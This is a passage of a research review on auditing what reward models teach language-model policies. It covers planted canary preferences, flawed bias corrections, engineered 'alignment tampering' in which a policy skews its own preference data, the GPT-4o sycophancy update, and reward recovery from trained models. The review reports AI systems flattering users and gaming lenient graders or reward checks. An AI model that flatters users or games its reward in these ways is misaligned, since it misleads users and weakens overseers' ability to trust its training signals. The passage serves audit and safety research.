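Investigators can also plant a preference, so that they know what the reward model learned. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) did this in *Behavioral Canaries* as a way to detect whether a company trains on documents that its users upload. They put a rare marker in some documents, and they rated answers about those documents higher when the answers contained an odd pattern, such as a string of emoji or a signature in capital letters. These examples made up 1% of the training data. The researchers trained reward models on the ratings, then used the reward models to train policies of about 2 billion parameters.

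The reward models learned the preference. On two datasets, they scored an answer with the pattern 0.48 and 0.53 points higher when the document contained the marker. In the policies, the marker made the pattern only about 8% and 13% more likely (log-probability increases of 0.08 and 0.12).

Chen and colleagues divide the second pair of numbers by the first and conclude that 17 to 23% of the signal reached the policy. That percentage is hard to interpret because it divides log-probability by reward points. In the reweighting formula, an answer's log-probability rises by β times its score, so perfect transfer at β = 0.2 would give a ratio of about 0.2, and a larger β would give a higher ratio. The result does show that a clear preference in a reward model can change the policy too little for anyone reading its answers to notice.

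The amount of transfer also varied between runs. The experiment used 50 policies per dataset trained with the marked documents and 50 trained without them. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the clean policies, the test detected 67% of the policies trained with marked documents on one dataset and 60% on the other. So a third or more of the policies whose reward models had learned the preference were hard to tell from policies whose reward models hadn't. Neither the training algorithm (PPO or GRPO) nor the choice between two base models made a significant difference. The base model result seems to conflict with the Mistral experiment, but a string of emoji is probably about equally unfamiliar to any base model, whereas base models already differ in how long and flattering their responses are.

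### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

Training a policy is expensive, so developers usually check a corrected reward model on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers that other models wrote. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature or removes something useful. This holds however many features the benchmark covers, even with a perfect measure of each answer's quality.

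Their proof uses a simplified setting. Suppose a reward model adds one point for each standard deviation of length, one for confidence and one for real quality, and a developer removes the length term. If the features are normally distributed and training has its ideal effect, training at strength 1 shifts the average of each feature by that feature's covariance with the score. The length term therefore also shifted every feature that correlated with length in the base policy's answers, and removing it reverses those shifts. If the base policy's longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, then removing the length term raises average confidence by half a standard deviation.

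| Base policy's correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence after the correction | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.4 | Relocated bias, worse answers |
| 0 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, correction and benchmark are the same in all four rows, so any number calculated from the benchmark is the same too. Only the base policy differs, and the benchmark contains none of that policy's answers.

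A companion theorem shows that measuring the trained policies' own answers is enough to distinguish the four results. This is nearly true by definition, since the results are defined by changes in confidence and quality, but the theorem is useful for specifying what to collect. The investigator needs one policy trained on the original scores and one trained on the corrected scores, and must compare real quality and every suspect feature between them. A bias that moved to an unmeasured feature would still go unnoticed.

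The theorem proves only that such base policies can exist, not that they are common, so a benchmark may still be a fair guide on average. It also applies only to test answers that came from somewhere other than the base policy. An investigator who samples the base policy can estimate the correlations in the first two columns directly, much as Wang and colleagues did for their forecasts.

Correlations of this kind occur in real answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore make a policy more affirming when it gives personal advice. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in their training experiment, but they measured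 it as giving up a correct answer under pressure, which is a different behaviour.

### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published ways of removing a length preference, the projection method of Fein and colleagues and a calibration method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. The calibration method fits a curve of score against length across many answers and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt, let the original and corrected versions of five reward models each choose the best one, and compared the choices.

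Within prompts, calibration slightly increased the average size of the correlation between score and length, from 0.103 to 0.116, and in three reward models it turned a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones. The usual check showed a large improvement, with the average size of the correlation falling from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to a set of general prompts, but it pools answers to different prompts, whose scores aren't comparable.

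| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After calibration | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The length-adjusted win rates measure how often a judge preferred the corrected reward model's choice to the original's, so 50% means no improvement. Projection helped four of the five reward models and hurt AllenAI-Llama-8B, which already penalized long answers. On school mathematics, calibration also lowered the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%.

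Most of these effects are small. Fein and Lamparth worked on both the projection method and the re-test, and they ran calibration at a default setting that its inventors suggest adjusting. I would put more weight on the within-prompt correlations than on the ranking of the two methods, because the correlations show a preference changing direction while the standard check shows it almost gone.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases. In five, some measure of real quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of them the evidence comes from the re-tests above. Twelve others reported better policies but tracked too few other features to rule out that the bias had moved to another feature. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the effect of the correction on a policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's answers.

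The linear-probe penalty of Papadatos and Freedman is among the thirteen because they didn't check whether the less sycophantic feedback was still good. Their result also depended on the reward model. With a second reward model, best-of-N sampling under the ordinary score already made the feedback less sycophantic, so the penalty had less to correct.

A correction can miss this demanding standard and still have worked. In that case, though, the claim that "the developers removed the length bias" is weak evidence about what a released policy was trained toward instead.

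### Benchmark rank and policy quality

If fixed tests miss so much, a reward model's leaderboard rank may be a poor guide to the policy it produces. Lamparth and colleagues describe an early example from Ivison and colleagues (2024), who trained policies against four reward models. The reward model with the best RewardBench score (79.8) produced the weakest policy, and one that scored 73.6 produced the strongest. But this is weak evidence, because the policies' averages spanned only 1.2 points, each average came from a single run, and training against the larger reward models used a different KL penalty.

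Later studies are more systematic and more encouraging. In 2025, Wen and colleagues (in a different study from the one about misled raters) trained ten reward models on data with increasing amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the resulting policies' performance was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models and found that its scores strongly predicted best-of-N performance. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. That fits the theorem, in which changing only the base policy changes the outcome.

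Accuracy is much less useful for comparing reward models of similar quality. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. Their accuracy on one benchmark fell between 73 and 76%, and its correlation with the quality of the trained policies was only 0.37. A score that also checked the reasoning behind each choice had a correlation of 0.95. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap", and reports that its own test, built around individual users' preferences, tracks policy quality better than other benchmarks.

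A large difference in benchmark accuracy between two reward models is some evidence of which one will produce the better policy, but a small difference is almost none. Benchmark accuracy also doesn't show which features a policy picked up.

### When the policy's own answers shape the reward model

The policy can also influence the reward model, because developers often collect preference pairs from the model they are about to train. To build an extreme case, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on this pattern: when a prompt contained "can you", the model wrote a good answer that mentioned "AI" about half the time, and otherwise a worse one that didn't.

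They then built preference pairs in the usual way. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a pair. Only the winning answer mentioned AI in 41% of pairs, and only the losing answer did in 0.1%. When people labelled the pairs, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. When two answers had otherwise similar content, a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices scored the version with "AI" higher 77% of the time, although GPT-4.1 itself preferred the version without it 79% of the time.

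Training against this reward model raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. The same thing happened with DPO, which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The preference is an artefact, since the raters didn't want the word and it didn't help users.

Another test replaced the reward model with four public ones that had never seen the tampered data. On matched pairs, all four preferred answers without the word. Best-of-N selection still picked answers with the word more often as N grew, because the policy's better answers were the ones that contained it. So a feature becoming more common during training is not enough to show that the reward model favours it.

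They also tested the reward model's contribution alone by training two policies without the built-in link between quality and "AI", using reward models that had learned from the tampered pairs. The share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10% to 21% in one policy and from 11% to 15% in the other. These increases were much smaller than the original policy's, which suggests that the link in the original policy's answers caused most of its increase.

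The usual remedies also limited how much the policies improved. Two reward-modelling methods meant to resist such exploitation kept the share of answers mentioning AI to 59–67%, but the policies improved much less. Collecting fresh preference data from the trained policy and starting again did not suppress the effect until the fifth round, and it also slowed improvement. By then, both answers in most new pairs mentioned AI, so the pairs no longer taught the reward model to favour the word.

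Hahm and colleagues engineered these policies and leave open whether such a pattern arises by itself. But it would require only an ordinary correlation, such as a policy's better answers also being more flattering or more enthusiastic about some brand. When the researchers made biased answers only slightly better than unbiased ones, best-of-16 still raised the share of biased answers from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds were equally good, the share didn't rise.

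### A checklist for claims about transfer

Lamparth and colleagues end with recommendations for people who correct reward models. Most of these recommendations apply equally to showing whether a preference reached a policy.

- Train at least two base policies from different model families, with several seeds each. Include runs against the unmodified reward model, because without them the overconfident policies would have looked like an ordinary side effect of RLHF.
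- Track length, confidence and sycophancy in the policy's answers even if only one of them is under suspicion. Add a test of open-ended accuracy, since multiple-choice scores didn't move when TriviaQA accuracy fell.
- Calculate correlations between features and scores within each prompt.
- Report the spread of the reward model's scores on a fixed set of answers, before and after any edit, because an edit that shrinks the scores can make every preference seem to transfer less.
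- If a correction makes the policy worse, try a quarter or half of it. If a partial correction improves the policy, the full one was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something that helped users.
- Judge quality with a measure that doesn't share the reward model's criteria, or the policy will appear to improve simply because it learned what the reward model likes.
- Find out which model wrote the preference pairs. If it was the policy itself, check whether its better answers already had the feature before training.

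## Inferring the target when the reward model is missing or is one signal of several

Every item on that checklist requires running the reward model. For most deployed assistants, only the developer can do that, and the reward model is usually one of several training signals. Outsiders have the developer's public statements, the assistant's outputs, and sometimes its weights from before and after a stage of training.

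### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April and published two explanations within a week.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" when adjusting the model's personality, and that it routinely trains on signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

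In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI says it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

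OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway because users in small A/B tests seemed to like it. Those tests mostly measured approval, through thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it serves users better. OpenAI's first planned remedy was to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

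The episode doesn't prove that a reward model trained on user ratings made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and reported no training runs with the thumbs signal removed. It didn't describe the primary signal, so outsiders don't know whether that was a reward model, a set of rules or a mixture. OpenAI also changed memory and added fresher data at the same time. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

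### Why the weights matter

Even full access to the thumbs signal would not have shown how much it contributed to the result. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 2 points above the correction. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction leads by 0.4 in the combined score, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeing answer leads by 0.2. By the reweighting formula, at strength 5, a policy that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 3% of the time under the first weights and 40% under the second.

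Neither signal changed between the two cases. An investigator who examined only the thumbs signal would correctly find that it favours agreement, but would get the direction of the policy's shift wrong in the first case. Published signal weights wouldn't be enough either, because a signal whose scores vary more between answers has more influence at the same weight.

The developer can do better by retraining without each signal in turn and measuring how often the policy agrees with mistaken users. Logging takes less compute. *What Broke & Why* advises recording every training answer with the reward from each component and flags for suspicious behaviour, because the total score goes up when a policy games it. Such a log would show whether agreeing answers got most of their reward from user feedback. It wouldn't replace retraining, because removing a signal also changes which answers the policy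 later writes.

### The reward implied by a trained policy

Developers who use DPO (direct preference optimization) never train a separate reward model, but the policy itself then contains an implicit reward. The formula comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who rearranged the reweighting formula to solve for the score:

r(y) = (1/β) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + (1/β) × log Z

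Here π₀ is the reference model, normally the policy as it stood before DPO. The Z term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. What remains is the logarithm of how much more probable training made the answer, times a constant. DPO puts this quantity in place of the score in the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy until it fits the raters' choices. (Rafailov and colleagues write the constant as β, where the formula above has 1/β.)

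Suppose the constant is 0.1 in the example of the user who wants antibiotics for a cold. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is a large negative number.

| Answer | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, trained policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees and drafts the request | −60 | −52 | +8 | 0.8 |
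| Corrects the user | −58 | −55 | +3 | 0.3 |

The agreeing answer leads by 0.5, which corresponds to about 62% of raters preferring it. The trained policy is 20 times as likely to write the agreeing answer as the correction, so someone who looked only at the policy might infer an overwhelming preference. The reference model is needed to see how much of that ratio came from training. The constant is also needed, because if it were 0.2, the same probabilities would imply a lead of 1.0 and a 73% preference.

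The calculation requires the probability that each model gives to a text the investigator chooses. The investigator can get these probabilities from both models' weights or from a service that returns them. Sampling isn't enough, because an answer with a log-probability of −52 would turn up about once in 10²² tries. For closed models, outsiders usually have neither the probabilities nor the reference model.

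When both models are open, an investigator can also split the log ratio by token and might find, for instance, that 5 of the agreeing answer's 8 points came from its opening words, "You're right". The same calculation works for policies trained in other ways, but then it measures the combined effect of all the training between the two checkpoints, including any fine-tuning on demonstrations. This is useful when several signals were mixed, although the calculation can't separate them.

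Several comparisons have found that the implicit reward predicts raters' choices less well than an ordinary reward model does. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) trained both on the same summarisation data, in the same order, and found lower validation accuracy for DPO across three model sizes and four random seeds, possibly because an ordinary reward model is trained only on its score at the end of the answer, whereas DPO's loss applies to every token. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the two fit their training data about equally well, but on five kinds of unfamiliar data the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) looks for the cause in how each kind of model computes its score.

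The lower accuracy matters less for this purpose, because the investigator wants to know what the policy learned, including its mistakes. The bigger difficulty is that an investigator can't use DPO's implicit reward, as they could an RLHF reward model, to compare what training rewarded with what the policy adopted. The implicit reward already includes the policy's failures to learn and its own generalisation to new prompts, so the preference data is the only independent evidence of what training rewarded.

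### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. To test the method on language models, researchers train a policy on a known reward, hide that reward, try to recover it from the policy's answers, and compare the result with the original.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two Pythia models of 70 and 410 million parameters. The hidden reward was a toxicity classifier that scored less toxic text higher. The researchers paired non-toxic text from the trained policy with toxic text from the model before training, and fitted a single layer on the base model's internal states to score the non-toxic text higher. They doubled the loss when the toxic text scored higher.

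The recovered rewards sorted toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, slightly better than the hidden classifier. Since they outperformed the classifier, they must differ from it, so their accuracy shows that the method learned to detect toxicity but not that it recovered the reward the policy was trained on.

The researchers also used the recovered rewards to train new policies. With the smaller model, the rate of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. With the larger model, the two rewards gave 22.3% and 22.2%, down from 23.7%. The original training had barely changed this model, so the match is weak evidence.

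A more serious concern is that Joselowitz and colleagues knew the target in advance. They chose pairs that differed in toxicity, and for a closed model they recommend choosing prompts that capture the property of interest. The method is therefore better at checking a suspected target than at discovering an unsuspected one.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Besides the constant for each prompt and the overall scale, which even a reward model's scores can leave undetermined, behaviour leaves two larger gaps.

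It is hard to infer the reward for answers the trained policy rarely writes. Suppose the base policy uses a slur in 1% of its answers and training at strength 1 gives slurs a penalty of 5 points. The rate falls to about 1 in 15,000. With a penalty of 50 points, it falls to practically zero. A thousand samples would probably contain no slurs in either case, so we couldn't use them to tell whether the penalty was 5 points or 50.

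The other ambiguity concerns features that change together, such as length and accuracy. The preference data used to train reward models has the same ambiguity, but here the investigator has to resolve it without that data.

Joselowitz and colleagues observed the problem directly. Their fitting process produced 60 candidate rewards for the smaller model, one after each pass through the data. Among eight that performed similarly well, some gave large penalties to toxic sentences, while others gave large bonuses to non-toxic ones. The researchers see this variety as a strength because it offers several plausible accounts of human preferences, but it leaves open what a particular policy was trained toward.

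In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They start with a broad distribution over the weights of a linear score, update it with pairs of answers from the trained and untrained policies, and repeat the update over five rounds of data. The distribution narrowed with each round.

A narrower distribution isn't necessarily more accurate. Five rounds produced a far narrower distribution than a single round, but accuracy was about the same (75.2% against 76.0%). The method also considers only rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, so the distribution can narrow around the best of a poor set of candidates.

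Their other tests are more persuasive. A policy trained on the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Policies trained on the rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original classifier did. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords, the uncertainty in the reward could be used to identify the affected outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, while a toxicity classifier applied to the outputs did little better than guessing. An investigator could use this uncertainty to identify prompts where the recovered reward can't be trusted.

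*Learning from Failures* (2025) instead focuses on the pairs that a recovered reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. This approach beat earlier inverse methods on the same kind of detoxification task.

### Recovering a reward from samples

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for larger models in *IR³*. For each prompt, they took one answer from the trained policy and several from the base policy, and trained a network to pick out the trained policy's answer. An optimal network scores each answer as the log ratio in the implicit reward, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The method therefore estimates the implicit reward without access to either model's probabilities.

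In one test, 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policies were trained on five known reward models, and each recovered reward was compared with the original. The rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.89. When new policies were trained on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 preferred their answers to the original policies' 46 to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good.

The accuracies in these three studies aren't comparable, because the researchers measured them against different things:

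| Study | Hidden reward | Policy size, parameters | Accuracy | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Toxicity classifier | 70 and 410 million | 84.2%, 88.5% | Labels on toxic and non-toxic sentences |
| Bou and colleagues | Toxicity classifier | 1 and 8 billion | 75.2%, 77.3% | Which text the trained policy wrote |
| Bou and colleagues | Helpfulness reward model | 1 and 8 billion | 72.5%, 72.9% | Which text the trained policy wrote |
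| Beigi and colleagues | Five public reward models | 7 billion | 83.8–87.8% | The hidden reward model's choices |

Only the last row measures how well the method recovered the reward itself. ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 separate outputs, has the lowest figure in that row. This may mean that mixed rewards are harder to recover, though one case isn't enough to establish that.

Beigi and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the recovered reward to find out what it favoured. For a policy that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 suspicious features, which they grouped into verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. They needed roughly 100 to 500 examples of answers already known to exploit the reward to find these features, and they acknowledge that this limits the method's use for faults nobody has anticipated.

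This would be harder to apply to a commercial assistant. The experiments used one reward and a known base policy, but an outsider would usually have to use an earlier release as the base. The recovered reward would then reflect every difference between the two releases, including those unrelated to reward. For example, OpenAI reduced much of the damage from the GPT-4o update by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) before it restored the old version. Comparing samples from before and after that change would have produced a reward that penalized flattery, although no training had applied one.

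### Reading the feedback from a policy's activations

An earlier approach looked for the reward inside the trained policy. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah et al., 2023; published at NeurIPS 2024) tested whether a policy's internal activations predict the feedback it was trained on. Its models were tiny by current standards, and the work is now mainly of historical interest.

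In one experiment, researchers trained three models with 70 to 160 million parameters on a reward equal to the sum of the sentiment scores of the words in a film review. The scores came from a public word list. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers that had changed most, and trained a probe on the resulting features to estimate how strongly each word had been rewarded.

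The estimates were poor. Their rank correlations with the true word scores were between 0.02 and 0.09, and only one of the three was statistically significant. The probe got the sign right for 76 to 92% of words, but it rated "precious" as negative. It was more accurate for words the policy wrote often, which makes sense if a policy learns little about the reward for words it rarely produces.

In another experiment, the researchers used DPO to train policies to be either helpful and harmless or toxic. Probes then distinguished rewarded from unrewarded text with at least 99.8% accuracy. But the texts differed in how toxic, dangerous or biased they were, and a language model probably represents those differences even without training on feedback. The researchers didn't report results for the same probe on the models before DPO, so the high accuracy can't be attributed to the feedback.

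Two other checks came closer to isolating the effect of training. In a variant with a different sentiment reward, GPT-4 described 21 of 50 features in a trained model as concerning opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 of 50 in the base model. Marks and colleagues conclude that this can't show the model internalised the reward. Zeroing the features that GPT-4 had linked to the training task lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and had no effect in the third. These features therefore account for only a small part of what the models learned.

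The later work by Beigi and colleagues avoids the problem of the missing control. It defines its recovered reward by the difference between the trained policy and the base policy, so what the policy represented before training largely cancels out.

### Written criteria and the grader that applies them

When a language model grades answers against a rubric, part of the target is written in plain language. OpenAI says its reward signals consider, among other things, agreement with its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Outsiders can understand such a document more easily than a reward model's weights. But the policy learns from the grader's scores, which may not follow the text.

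Suppose a rubric for the antibiotics question gives 3 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. One reply reads, "Antibiotics don't always help with colds, but your doctor can prescribe them if you feel you need them." A strict grader would give this reply no points, but a lenient one would give it all 3. A policy trained on the lenient grader's scores would learn to mention the topic and then agree with the user, while someone who had read only the rubric would conclude that training rewarded accuracy.

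When a grader scores answers against a rubric, an investigator has to check whether the criteria describe what benefits the user and whether the grader's marks follow the criteria. The first check requires only the rubric and some knowledge of the subject. The second requires running the grader. The investigator can give it counterfactual pairs for each criterion and have experts mark a sample of the same answers. The sample should include answers from late in training, because by then the policy may have found answers that the grader marks incorrectly. If a judge is told only to pick the better answer, the investigator has no criteria to check, and the judge's biases, such as the tendency of some general models to favor flattery, directly affect the reward.

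*HERALD* (2026) applies a similar test to rewards for models that search for information and cite it. These rewards usually add up scores for correctness, supporting evidence, citation format and the cost of using tools. Before training any policy, the researchers wrote pairs of answers, one of which contained an exact rule violation, and checked which answer got the higher total reward. Sometimes the rule-breaking answer did, and a broader, stricter reward still let some violations through. They also warn against comparing the original reward only with a large bundle of extra checks, because that can't show whether one check would have been enough or whether the penalties cancel each other out.

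A correct check can also teach the policy almost nothing if it rarely triggers. Someone reading the code for HERALD's reward would have seen a clear rule against the violation, but only 18 of 58,368 attempts in the training run, about one in 3,200, triggered the added detector.
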